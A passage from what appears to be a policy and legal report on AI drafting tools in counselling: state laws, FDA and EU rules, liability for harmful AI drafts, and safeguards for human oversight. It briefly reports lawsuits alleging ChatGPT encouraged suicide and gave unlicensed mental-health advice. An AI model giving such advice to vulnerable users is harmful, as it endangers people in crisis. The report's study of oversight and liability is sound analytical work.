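Nevada and Utah also passed laws in 2025. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises the laws in the five states that followed.

| State | In force from | Main restriction | What the professional must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 7 May 2025 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their suppliers can't sell users' data | No duty to review drafts |
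| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Providers can't use AI in direct care, apart from administrative tasks | Check the accuracy of AI-generated billing and session records |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | AI can't deliver mental health services independently | Provide the service |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Nobody may present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | The restriction applies to developers and deployers |
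| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Nobody may offer AI therapy without a licensed professional | Provide the therapy |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | AI can't communicate therapeutically with clients unless the professional takes part in real time | Approve AI recommendations and treatment plans |
| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | AI can't make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans | Make those decisions |

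Nevada's wording is the broadest. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars providers from using AI "in connection with" care given directly to a patient, unless the task is administrative. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's social workers' association, NASW Nevada, tells members they can't delegate therapy or diagnosis to AI but may use it to assist them. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, in its comparison of state laws, describes administration as the only use Nevada permits. The statute supports the board's reading because it has no exception for help with treatment. A social worker who followed the association's advice could face discipline for unprofessional conduct.

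Nevada's separate penalty of up to $15,000 applies to companies that offer AI as professional care and to people who falsely present themselves as qualified to provide such care. The law names "counselor" as one of the titles that can mislead. An unlicensed crisis volunteer who uses that title could therefore face the penalty even if they never use AI, although they aren't among the providers whose use of AI the law restricts.

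By contrast, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI before first use, when a user returns after more than a week, and whenever a user asks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500. The law covers chatbots that converse with clients under "limited or no human oversight", so it probably doesn't apply to a draft that a counsellor reads and sends.

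The law also gives chatbot suppliers a defence against some licensing charges if they file a safety policy with the state and follow it. Among other things, they must test that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist, which would be hard to prove.

Therapists in Utah have other duties. The National Law Review's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* (2025) describes an earlier state law that sets stricter disclosure requirements for licensed professions when consumers interact with generative AI. Utah also offers therapists a 54-page letter on good practice, according to the Kansas board.

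The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) allows AI to communicate therapeutically with a client only while the professional, the client and the AI interact in real time. This probably permits a drafting tool in a live chat, but it probably rules out an app like Limbic Care, which talks to clients between sessions.

It is unclear whether Colorado law would allow the weekly written feedback used in the Swedish trial. The arrangement would be illegal if sending an approved draft counts as AI communicating with the client, because the psychologist and client were not online together, but legal if approval makes the draft the psychologist's own message. In a press release, the Colorado House Democrats described the law as limiting AI to administrative tasks, but according to the official summary, it also allows treatment plans that a professional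 has approved.

Vermont makes an exception for services that are part of research approved by an ethics or privacy board (quoted in Digital Health Insights, 2026). This could allow a trial in which some clients receive unreviewed AI feedback, a comparison missing from the Swedish study.

As introduced, Maine's *LD 2082* required therapists to explain how session data collected by AI would be stored, used for training and deleted. The legislature amended the bill before the governor signed it in April 2026.

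### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 903 would have allowed drafting tools more clearly. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). LegiScan lists no override, which would be rare and need a two-thirds vote in each house.

The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, detect mental states and perform triage if a licensed professional reviewed and approved what it did. A therapist could have used both a drafting tool and a suicide-risk flag, whose legality is doubtful in Illinois. Clients could have consented to recording verbally if the therapist noted it in their record, and those who refused would have kept their right to care.

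The bill also divided responsibility between therapists and their employers. An employer that required or authorised a tool would have had to deploy it lawfully and direct staff to use it lawfully. Therapists would not have faced discipline under the bill if a violation came solely from a feature they couldn't control in a tool they were required to use. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the licensing board's position on an earlier version as "support if amended".

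California law requires clinics and other health facilities to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about clinical matters and to explain how to reach a human. It exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, so the review in effect replaces the notice to the client. If the provider approves a draft without reading it properly, the exemption shouldn't apply, but the client has no way to tell that the message should have carried a disclaimer.

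### When a tool becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A 2016 federal law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
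- It supports or advises a health care professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. A tool like coTherapist gives a therapist something to check because it answers with cited passages from manuals, but a suicide-risk score or a draft reply on its own does not. Even a cited passage may not explain why the model produced that advice for a particular client.

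The FDA's guidance also treats urgency as a problem, because a clinician who must act at once, as in many crisis chats, may have no time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the law still includes the condition about independent review.

Software that advises an untrained volunteer doesn't qualify for this exclusion, because the volunteer isn't a health care professional. But it still counts as a device only if it has a medical purpose. Software promoted as making replies warmer may fall outside FDA regulation, while software promoted as treating depression probably won't, even if the two produce similar text.

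On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The meeting focused on products that treat patients directly, such as a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, so it did little to clarify how drafting tools would be regulated. At that time the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. SB 903 would have let FDA-cleared tools communicate with clients without a professional's prior approval, but few products, if any, would have qualified for this exemption.

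### What the EU demands of human oversight

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a human check requires. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

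Oversight measures should match the risk and the setting. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a drafting tool were high-risk, a service that gave it to a new volunteer handling three chats would struggle to meet that standard. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse when they received faulty recommendations.

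A counselling tool can count as high-risk in two main ways. The more likely is by being a medical device that an outside body must assess. EU device rules generally require this assessment for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A tool that helps a therapist choose a treatment for depression would probably need it. A tool that summarises emails about a family conflict, as CAIA does, may have no medical purpose and so fall outside the device rules.

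The other way a system can count as high-risk is if the Act lists its use. The list includes systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for sending emergency services, so it could cover a crisis line's risk score if the score is used to decide who gets an ambulance first. It also includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. That could cover software that analyses a client's voice, but would not cover software that reads typed messages.

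These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for medical devices. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Act also requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This probably doesn't apply to messages that AI drafts and a counsellor sends. A European client may therefore have no right under the AI Act to know that software drafted a message, although data protection law requires services to tell people how their health data is used.

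### Professional guidance

Professional bodies can ask for disclosure where the law doesn't require it. In its 2025 ethical guidance on AI, the American Psychological Association advises psychologists to tell clients about their use of it, obtain informed consent, check its output for accuracy and make the final judgement themselves. Unlike the Illinois consent rule, this advice applies whether or not anyone records the session.

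In a report from a work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, Cooper and colleagues take a similar position on disclosure. Neither document has the force of a statute, though a licensing board or court might consult them when judging a psychologist's conduct. Following the advice to check output also takes skill that many therapists haven't had the chance to develop, since most of those surveyed by Blease and colleagues had no professional training in AI.

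The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions* dates from 2018, before today's AI drafting tools, but its general duties still apply. Members must protect clients' confidentiality and tell them in advance about foreseeable limits to it, which would reasonably include sending clients' messages to an outside AI company. The code doesn't bind non-members, and people can offer counselling without joining the association because "counsellor" is not a legally protected title in the UK.

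### Protection and access

The main argument for strict limits is that a system can produce a plausible reply without being fit to treat someone. According to testimony to the Maine Legislature, core clinical tasks depend on a professional's training, experience and ethical judgement. The testimony also supported enforcement by existing licensing boards, which practitioners already know. Clients often can't judge whether a warm message is clinically sound, so it is reasonable to want a qualified person to be responsible for it.

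However, much of the evidence that persuaded lawmakers concerns chatbots that people use without a therapist involved. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) cites concern about "AI therapists" without clinical oversight and tragic outcomes involving companion chatbots. In Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025), the sponsor of the Illinois act said the state was stepping in against bots "pretending to be a therapist". These are good reasons to regulate chatbots, but they don't show that therapists should be barred from using a sentence drafted by AI.

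Critics argue that the laws will keep people from getting help. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* contends that the ban could deny residents safe and effective treatment. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office supporting SB 903, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Some apps have blocked users in states with bans, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, while many of the laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who lose access to a purpose-built app may turn to one of those chatbots instead.

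The argument about access is weaker for drafting tools, because nobody has shown that they let counsellors help more people. Banning a tool that saves no time would hardly affect access, but if one turns out to halve the time a therapist spends on weekly feedback, a ban would leave some people waiting longer for treatment.

The laws also protect clients unevenly. The strictest duties fall on licensed professionals, who are best able to spot a bad draft, while peer supporters are exempt in Illinois and would have been in California. The exemption makes sense because applying therapists' rules to peer support could close services that have no licensed staff. But it means that someone who writes to a peer platform about suicidal thoughts may receive an AI draft from an untrained stranger, with no state rule requiring a competent person to read it first.

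Online services also cross state lines. A therapist may have to turn a drafting tool off when writing to clients in Illinois and use it only in live chats with clients in Colorado, but may be able to use it freely with clients in Utah. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace that she would prefer a federal approach because it would bring more uniformity.

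## Who is responsible when a wrong suggestion harms a client?

In the United States, most of the legal risk falls on the counsellor who sends a harmful AI draft and on the counselling service they work for, because the developer is harder to sue. In the European Union, a new product liability law makes developers easier to sue from 9 December 2026. Moral responsibility depends more on whether the counsellor had a realistic chance of noticing the error.

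The legal answers are predictions from general rules. The well-publicised lawsuits over AI and mental health concern chatbots that people used without a counsellor. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports three suits in San Francisco that accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and encouraging suicide, among other things. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News) reports another lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems.

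If a client brought a similar claim over a drafting tool, the developer could argue that a trained person had read the text and chosen to send it. No ruling on such a case has become widely known. Clients may still have complained, since settlements are often confidential and licensing boards don't publish every complaint.

### Was the counsellor negligent?

Suppose the woman who gave away her dog writes to a crisis chat service in the United States. The counsellor is a trained, paid employee with two other chats open. The counsellor sends the AI's draft, a message of sympathy about the dog with a question about what might help her rest. That night she attempts suicide and survives with lasting injuries. She sues the counsellor, the service and the developer.

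In a negligence claim, the client must show that each of four elements is more likely than not: duty, breach, causation and damage. A counsellor who accepts a chat on a crisis service probably owes the client a duty of care, though a court might define it more narrowly for one anonymous conversation than for a course of therapy. The client's injuries clearly count as damage, so the main arguments would be about breach and causation.

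The counsellor breached their duty if they fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same position. Experts would testify about what such a counsellor does when a client gives away a pet and says she is tired. If an instruction to ask directly about suicide is in the service's own training manual, the counsellor has a weak defence. Arguing that they followed the draft would help only a little, because they were free to change it.

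*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines the equivalent problem for doctors. It considers whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right and whether the doctor follows it. In this analysis, doctors are generally safest from liability if they give standard care, whatever the AI recommends. A doctor who gives unusual treatment on the AI's advice is likely to be liable if it harms the patient.

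The same reasoning can be applied to the woman's message:

| What the tool does | What the counsellor does | Likely view of the counsellor if the client comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply that ignores the hint of suicide | Sends it | Negligent, because a competent counsellor would have asked |
| Drafts a reply that ignores the hint of suicide | Adds a direct question | Not negligent, if they also handle the answer well |
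| Warns of a suicide risk | Asks about it | Not negligent, if they also handle the answer well |
| Warns of a suicide risk | Ignores the warning | Negligent, with the warning as extra evidence |

This rule gives doctors little legal reason to follow AI advice that is better than standard care. That matters less in counselling, where the more common worry is a draft that falls short of ordinary good practice. But the standard of care can change. If most competent counsellors came to rely on risk flags, working without them might become negligent.

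Causation is probably the hardest element to prove. The woman has to show that she would probably not have attempted suicide if the counsellor had asked. Suppose experts agreed that her risk that night was 30% without the question and would have been 20% with it. Then:

chance that the omission made the difference = (30% − 20%) / 30% = 33%

The probability that the omission caused her suicide attempt is below 50%, so her claim would fail, even though the omission raised her risk by half. She would win only if asking the question would have cut her risk by more than half. Some US states soften this rule by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome. The counsellor might also argue that the attempt was the client's own act, but courts are less likely to accept this when the defendant's job included preventing suicide.

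### The service's liability

A harmed client is usually better off suing the service than the counsellor, because the service has more money and probably insurance. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and this would include negligence by a counsellor the service employs. If the counsellor was a freelancer, the client might have to show that the service presented the counsellor as its own and that the client relied on this. That may be fairly easy when clients see only the helpline's name.

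She could also sue the service for its own choices. The standard of care takes account of the counsellor's circumstances, so if a competent counsellor with three chats open would also have missed the sign, this one may not have been negligent. The service may still have been negligent, because it chose to have one person handle three chats at once. Her lawyers would also ask whether the service had tested the tool on indirect hints of suicide and told staff what the drafts tend to miss.

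The law is unsettled on how far a service must investigate a tool it buys. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a badly designed product that the treating doctor had selected. The court left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants, but observed that such a duty would be unwise if it cost a lot and merely duplicated the FDA's work. A helpline would find that argument harder to use, because the FDA has probably never examined the helpline's drafting tool.

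### The developer's liability in the United States

The woman could accuse the developer of negligence, for example in how it tested the tool. She could also claim that the tool was a defective product, without having to prove carelessness. The defect could be in the design, such as software that leaves earlier messages out of the prompt. It could also be a missing warning, if the developer knew that drafts often miss indirect signs of suicide risk and didn't say so.

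Most US courts have hesitated to apply product liability to health care software. They have tended to regard it as a service that supports a professional, who makes the final decision. This reasoning fits well when a tool drafts a message and a person decides whether to press "send". It is less convincing when that person is a new volunteer, who may lack the expertise to correct the software.

She would also have to show that the draft contributed to the error. The counsellor would say that the draft misled them, while the developer would say that a tired person with three chats open would have missed the dog anyway. Experiments on automation bias could show that the counsellor's account is plausible, but not that the draft misled this particular counsellor.

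### The new EU rules

Suppose instead that the woman lives in Germany and the developer first sold the tool in the EU in January 2027. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while older ones stay under the previous law. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product.

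The recitals (introductory explanations) in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) count AI systems and software used over the internet as products. But information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book, for example. A developer might argue that a draft reply is only information. It seems more natural to treat the tool as the product and the bad draft as evidence of a fault in it, but courts have yet to decide.

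The woman's physical injuries would qualify for compensation. Medically recognised damage to her psychological health would too, but ordinary distress would not.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, which for a crisis chat tool surely includes use by a hurried counsellor. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. Such a failure could matter a great deal for a suicide-risk flag, and less for a drafting tool sold to save time. One missed hint wouldn't automatically make either tool defective, since nobody can expect software to catch every case.

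The woman would still have to prove the defect and its link to her injuries, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

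The most important rule for drafting tools is that another person's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a defect in the tool helped cause the harm, the developer owes the client the same compensation even though a counsellor approved the draft. Courts may reduce compensation if the client was at fault. Treating a suicide attempt as fault would be harsh when the developer built the tool for people at risk of one, but the directive doesn't expressly rule this out.

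A helpline can also count as a manufacturer if it builds its own tool or substantially modifies one it bought. The rules cover only commercial activity, but this can include free products and products made for publicly funded services, so a charity may not be exempt.

Some countries will miss the deadline for passing the necessary laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that three member states had passed them and 12 had drafts. On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so clients in countries that miss the deadline may have to use the old rules for a while.

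The directive also doesn't help with claims against a counsellor or a service that merely uses a tool. Those claims depend on each country's negligence rules. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament want AI liability legislation back, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including how to assign responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

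### How contracts shift the cost

Contracts between the service and the developer help determine who pays in the end. According to Medical Economics (2025), they can shift liability long before a case reaches court, for instance through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses.

Suppose a US court orders the service to pay the woman $900,000, and the developer's terms cap its liability to the service at one year's fees, or $20,000. The service could recover at most $20,000 under the contract, even if the tool's design was the main cause of the harm. The cap doesn't bind the woman, who never agreed to it, so she could still sue the developer. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract.

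Some developers accept more risk. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects an eye disease in people with diabetes, carries malpractice insurance for the system and assumes liability for injuries arising from it. A counselling service could ask the developer of its tool for similar terms. A developer that refuses may lack confidence in its tool or be too small to afford the insurance.

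### A licensed therapist or an unpaid volunteer

The case against the counsellor would be stronger if they were a licensed therapist who gave the woman written feedback every week. The therapist would have more training, some knowledge of her history and time to reread the draft. Laws such as the one in Illinois also leave professionals fully responsible for AI output. A licensing board can usually act without proof that an error caused an injury, so a therapist could lose their licence over a message even if no court would award damages for it.

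An unpaid volunteer has more protection. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally shields volunteers for non-profit organisations and government bodies from liability for ordinary negligence in their assigned work. It doesn't protect them from liability for gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Overlooking the line about the dog during a busy shift would probably be ordinary negligence, but approving drafts for an hour without reading them might not be.

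The Act doesn't protect the helpline itself, so the woman would mainly have to seek compensation from it. Some states limit what charities have to pay, which could leave her with little if the developer isn't liable.

The Act doesn't cover the many peer supporters who volunteer for commercial companies. Their legal duty may be slight, because they never offered professional care. US law generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users write, but a platform whose own tool drafted the message would have a weaker claim to that protection.

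### A counsellor who rejects a correct warning

Now suppose the tool flagged the woman's message as a possible sign of suicide risk, and the counsellor dismissed the flag as another false alarm. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people would judge the counsellor more harshly than if the tool had missed the sign too.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. Members of the public read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed.

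AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that the study had 1,334 participants and that the share who held the radiologist liable rose to 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed. The share fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. The gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, since each of the five versions had fewer than 300 participants, but the increase to 72.9% is too large for that.

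Evidence of how often the flag is wrong could therefore help a counsellor, because a jury would otherwise hear about the one alarm that was right and not about the many false ones before it. Frequent false alarms are a weaker excuse in a chat than in radiology, though, because responding to the flag may take only one question. A counsellor who asks the woman about suicide, gets a convincing answer and then overrules the flag is in a much better position than one who never asks.

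In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians worried about their legal position when their own assessment differs from a suicide-risk tool's. If counsellors fear blame whenever they overrule the tool's warnings, they may send police or an ambulance to people who don't need them.

How the person works with the AI also affects mock jurors' judgements. In a 2026 study, which had nearly 300 participants according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, participants read about a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that some read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, with the AI's result available, while others read that the radiologist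 had examined it first without the AI and then again with it. Participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had examined the scan only once. They may have been rewarding visible effort, since the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions.

### How people judge doctors who follow AI advice

Other experiments test the theory by Price and colleagues that doctors become liable by following unusual advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

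*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The study included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts and have no lay juries in malpractice cases. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

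| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give unusual care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give unusual care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

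(The paper prints 60.07 instead of 6.07, an obvious slip.)

The two middle rows are the most useful for the case of the AI draft. In both, the doctor gave an unusual treatment and the patient was harmed. They differ only in whether the AI had recommended the treatment or advised against it. When the AI had recommended it, US adults rated the doctor 1.22 points more favourably in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, but German adults only 0.07. US jurors might therefore be somewhat more lenient towards a counsellor who sent a bad AI draft than towards one who wrote the same message against the tool's advice.

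This leniency may not carry over to counselling. An unusual dose could be a choice suited to a particular patient, whereas a reply that misses a hint of suicide looks like an oversight. The studies also excluded many participants, including nearly half of the US sample in 2023, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. Participants did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, although the verdict each side expects influences what they settle for.

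### Blame without much control

A court may decide who has to pay without settling who deserves the blame. People are usually to blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing, and could have acted differently. The counsellor partly meets both conditions, because the line about the dog was on the screen and they could have discarded the draft. But they didn't write the system prompt, choose the model or decide how many chats to take.

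*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person in this position can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but argues that those perceptions can influence official inquiries and the law.

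One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and the press blamed human error. Yet the control room had no direct display of the relevant water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters.

Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the systems. The manufacturer also already knew the sensors could ice up.

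Blame can fall on the machine or its manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technician couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and that investigators had found the manufacturer at fault before the story became public.

The counsellor's case falls between these examples. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the counsellor had the crucial information in front of them. The idea of a crumple zone would fit better if the counsellor had taken over the chat from a colleague and read an AI summary that left out the dog. They could then have found the warning sign only by rereading the whole conversation, which the summary was meant to spare them.

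### Does signing a message make it yours?

Many professionals would say that whoever signs a message is responsible for it, however it was written. One interviewee in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* described a hypothetical case in which a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient then died by suicide, and said, "It’s still the psychiatrist’s fault".

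There are good reasons for this view. The woman wrote to a person because she wanted someone's attention, and by sending the draft the counsellor implied that they had given it. The counsellor was also the last person who could have stopped the message. If signing carried less responsibility when software had written the text, counsellors would have less reason to read drafts carefully, and a service could weaken its duty to clients just by buying a tool.

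But this argument assumes that the counsellor could have refused to sign. A therapist who chooses to use a drafting tool to save time, and can take an hour over a reply, is fully responsible for the result. A counsellor who has to use the tool and answer three people within a minute each has much less choice. They should still have said so if they saw that they couldn't read the drafts properly, although a new volunteer may not realise this or feel able to object.

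The counsellor's signature doesn't prove that nobody else is responsible. If two people each forget to lock a door, the second person's mistake doesn't excuse the first person's. Similarly, the counsellor can be responsible for the message while the developer is responsible for a design that tends to miss hints of suicide.

### Dividing responsibility by control

One proposal is to divide responsibility according to who had control over the error. In the woman's case, the answer would depend on why nobody asked her about suicide:

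| Main cause of the error | Who had most control over it |
|---|---|
| The system prompt gave no instructions about suicide | Whoever wrote and tested the prompt |
| The software left her earlier messages out of the prompt | The developer |
| The service gave each counsellor three chats and a target for reply times | The service |
| The counsellor recognised the warning sign but sent the draft anyway | The counsellor |

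Dividing responsibility this way seems fairer than blaming whoever sent the message, and it gives each party a reason to fix the problems it can fix. By correcting a bad prompt once, a developer can save hundreds of counsellors from having to correct the resulting drafts one at a time.

Control on paper can differ from control in practice. For example, a developer could add a box that says "I have read this draft" without making errors any easier to notice. A better test would be to give other trained counsellors the same draft, workload and time. The counsellor bears much of the blame if most of them would have caught the error, but if most would have missed it, the blame shifts towards the tool and the working conditions. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, most of the doctors missed each serious error, so this test would shift much of the blame away from any individual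 doctor.

However, the test could excuse careless counsellors if most counsellors stop reading drafts properly, because carelessness would then look normal. The comparison should therefore be with counsellors who read each draft as carefully as the conditions allow.

The developer, the service and the counsellor could each have prevented the harm alone, so each can be seriously to blame without making the others less so. Their shares of the compensation, however, must add up to a fixed sum. It makes sense to let the client claim the full amount from any liable party and leave the parties to divide the cost afterwards. Otherwise, she might have to trace the error to a specific part of the system before anyone paid for her care. The EU directive already allows such claims when several manufacturers or suppliers are liable for the same damage.

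The counselling service is often the best party to compensate the client first, because it chose the tool, sets the workload and can buy insurance. It could then recover part of the cost from a developer whose product was at fault. For a counsellor who made an ordinary mistake, responsibility might mean giving an honest account, apologising and retraining rather than paying damages.

The main risk of this arrangement is that a small charity might close, or turn away the clients most likely to come to harm. A public compensation fund could reduce that risk, but it would weaken services' incentive to prevent errors unless those with poor safety records paid more into it.

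A service that accepts a larger share of the liability won't necessarily pay more. Suppose it currently pays half the cost of 12 harmful errors a year, which equals the full cost of six. If a drafting tool cut the errors to five and the service paid for them in full, it would still save money. If the tool cut them only to eight, the service would pay more than before and might decide against using it, even though four fewer clients would be harmed each year.

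## What safeguards make human oversight real?

For the check to work, a service that requires a person to approve AI drafts also has to give that person the time, skill and information to find errors, and measure how many they find. Studies of counselling tasks support some safeguards, while support for others comes from medicine and teaching or from practical arguments.

### When a human check protects the tool

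Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a human check can make a faulty tool look safe. He examined 41 policy documents on government software, such as tools that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. The weakest policies ban only decisions made "solely" by software, others require officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

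Green finds that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow wrong advice, and they are often wrong when they overrule the software. Explaining how the software reached its answer can even make them trust a wrong answer more. Yet when a policy requires human oversight, officials may accept a tool they wouldn't trust to act alone. Blame for its errors then shifts from the leaders who adopted it to frontline staff, who have little power over it.

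One of his examples is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court praised such scores as reliable but required a list of concerns to accompany them. A helpline gives its volunteers similarly conflicting guidance if it tells them that drafts will save time but any of them could be dangerous.

Green would make institutions justify a tool before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. If a tool is safe only when people correct it often, he would have the agency improve it or stop using it.

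His evidence mostly concerns predictions and predates today's drafting tools. A counsellor can sometimes see what is wrong with a drafted sentence, which a judge can't do with a score. But the doctors who missed a child's diabetic emergency were also reading a plain-language draft, so being able to read the text may not help much with omissions.

### Oversight as a job someone designs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that human oversight can fail and may sometimes be impossible. They treat it as a task that organisations must design, assign to trained people and evaluate. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a record of approvals isn't enough to show that it works.

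They also divide oversight into layers. In a crisis service, a volunteer who deletes a bad draft protects one client. A clinical lead who finds the same fault in 40 drafts can have the system prompt corrected, and a compliance officer can enforce the law and the developer's contract. Clients then don't rely on volunteers alone to protect them from faults that only the developer can fix.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that overseers need knowledge of the system, influence over what it does, the ability to stay attentive, and a reason to care about the task. A very accurate tool can weaken their motivation by leaving them little to contribute.

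Gaube and Green reach different conclusions, but both want evidence that oversight works. A framework doesn't supply that evidence, so a service still has to ask what each safeguard does, how well it works and what it costs.

### Safeguards with evidence from counselling tasks

A tool can suggest phrases for a reply the counsellor has already written, instead of drafting the whole reply, so the counsellor has to think about the client before seeing the AI's wording. The HAILEY trial didn't compare phrases with whole drafts or test whether supporters caught errors, so it supports phrases as a writing aid more than as a safety measure. Even a short phrase can be false, as when HAILEY suggested wording that implied supporters had shared a client's experience.

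Counsellors who use a phrase tool instead of full drafts lose some of the help a draft can give, such as a reply in another language or a reminder of something they missed. The tool could still offer reminders by checking the counsellor's reply against the client's message and flagging any line the reply doesn't address.

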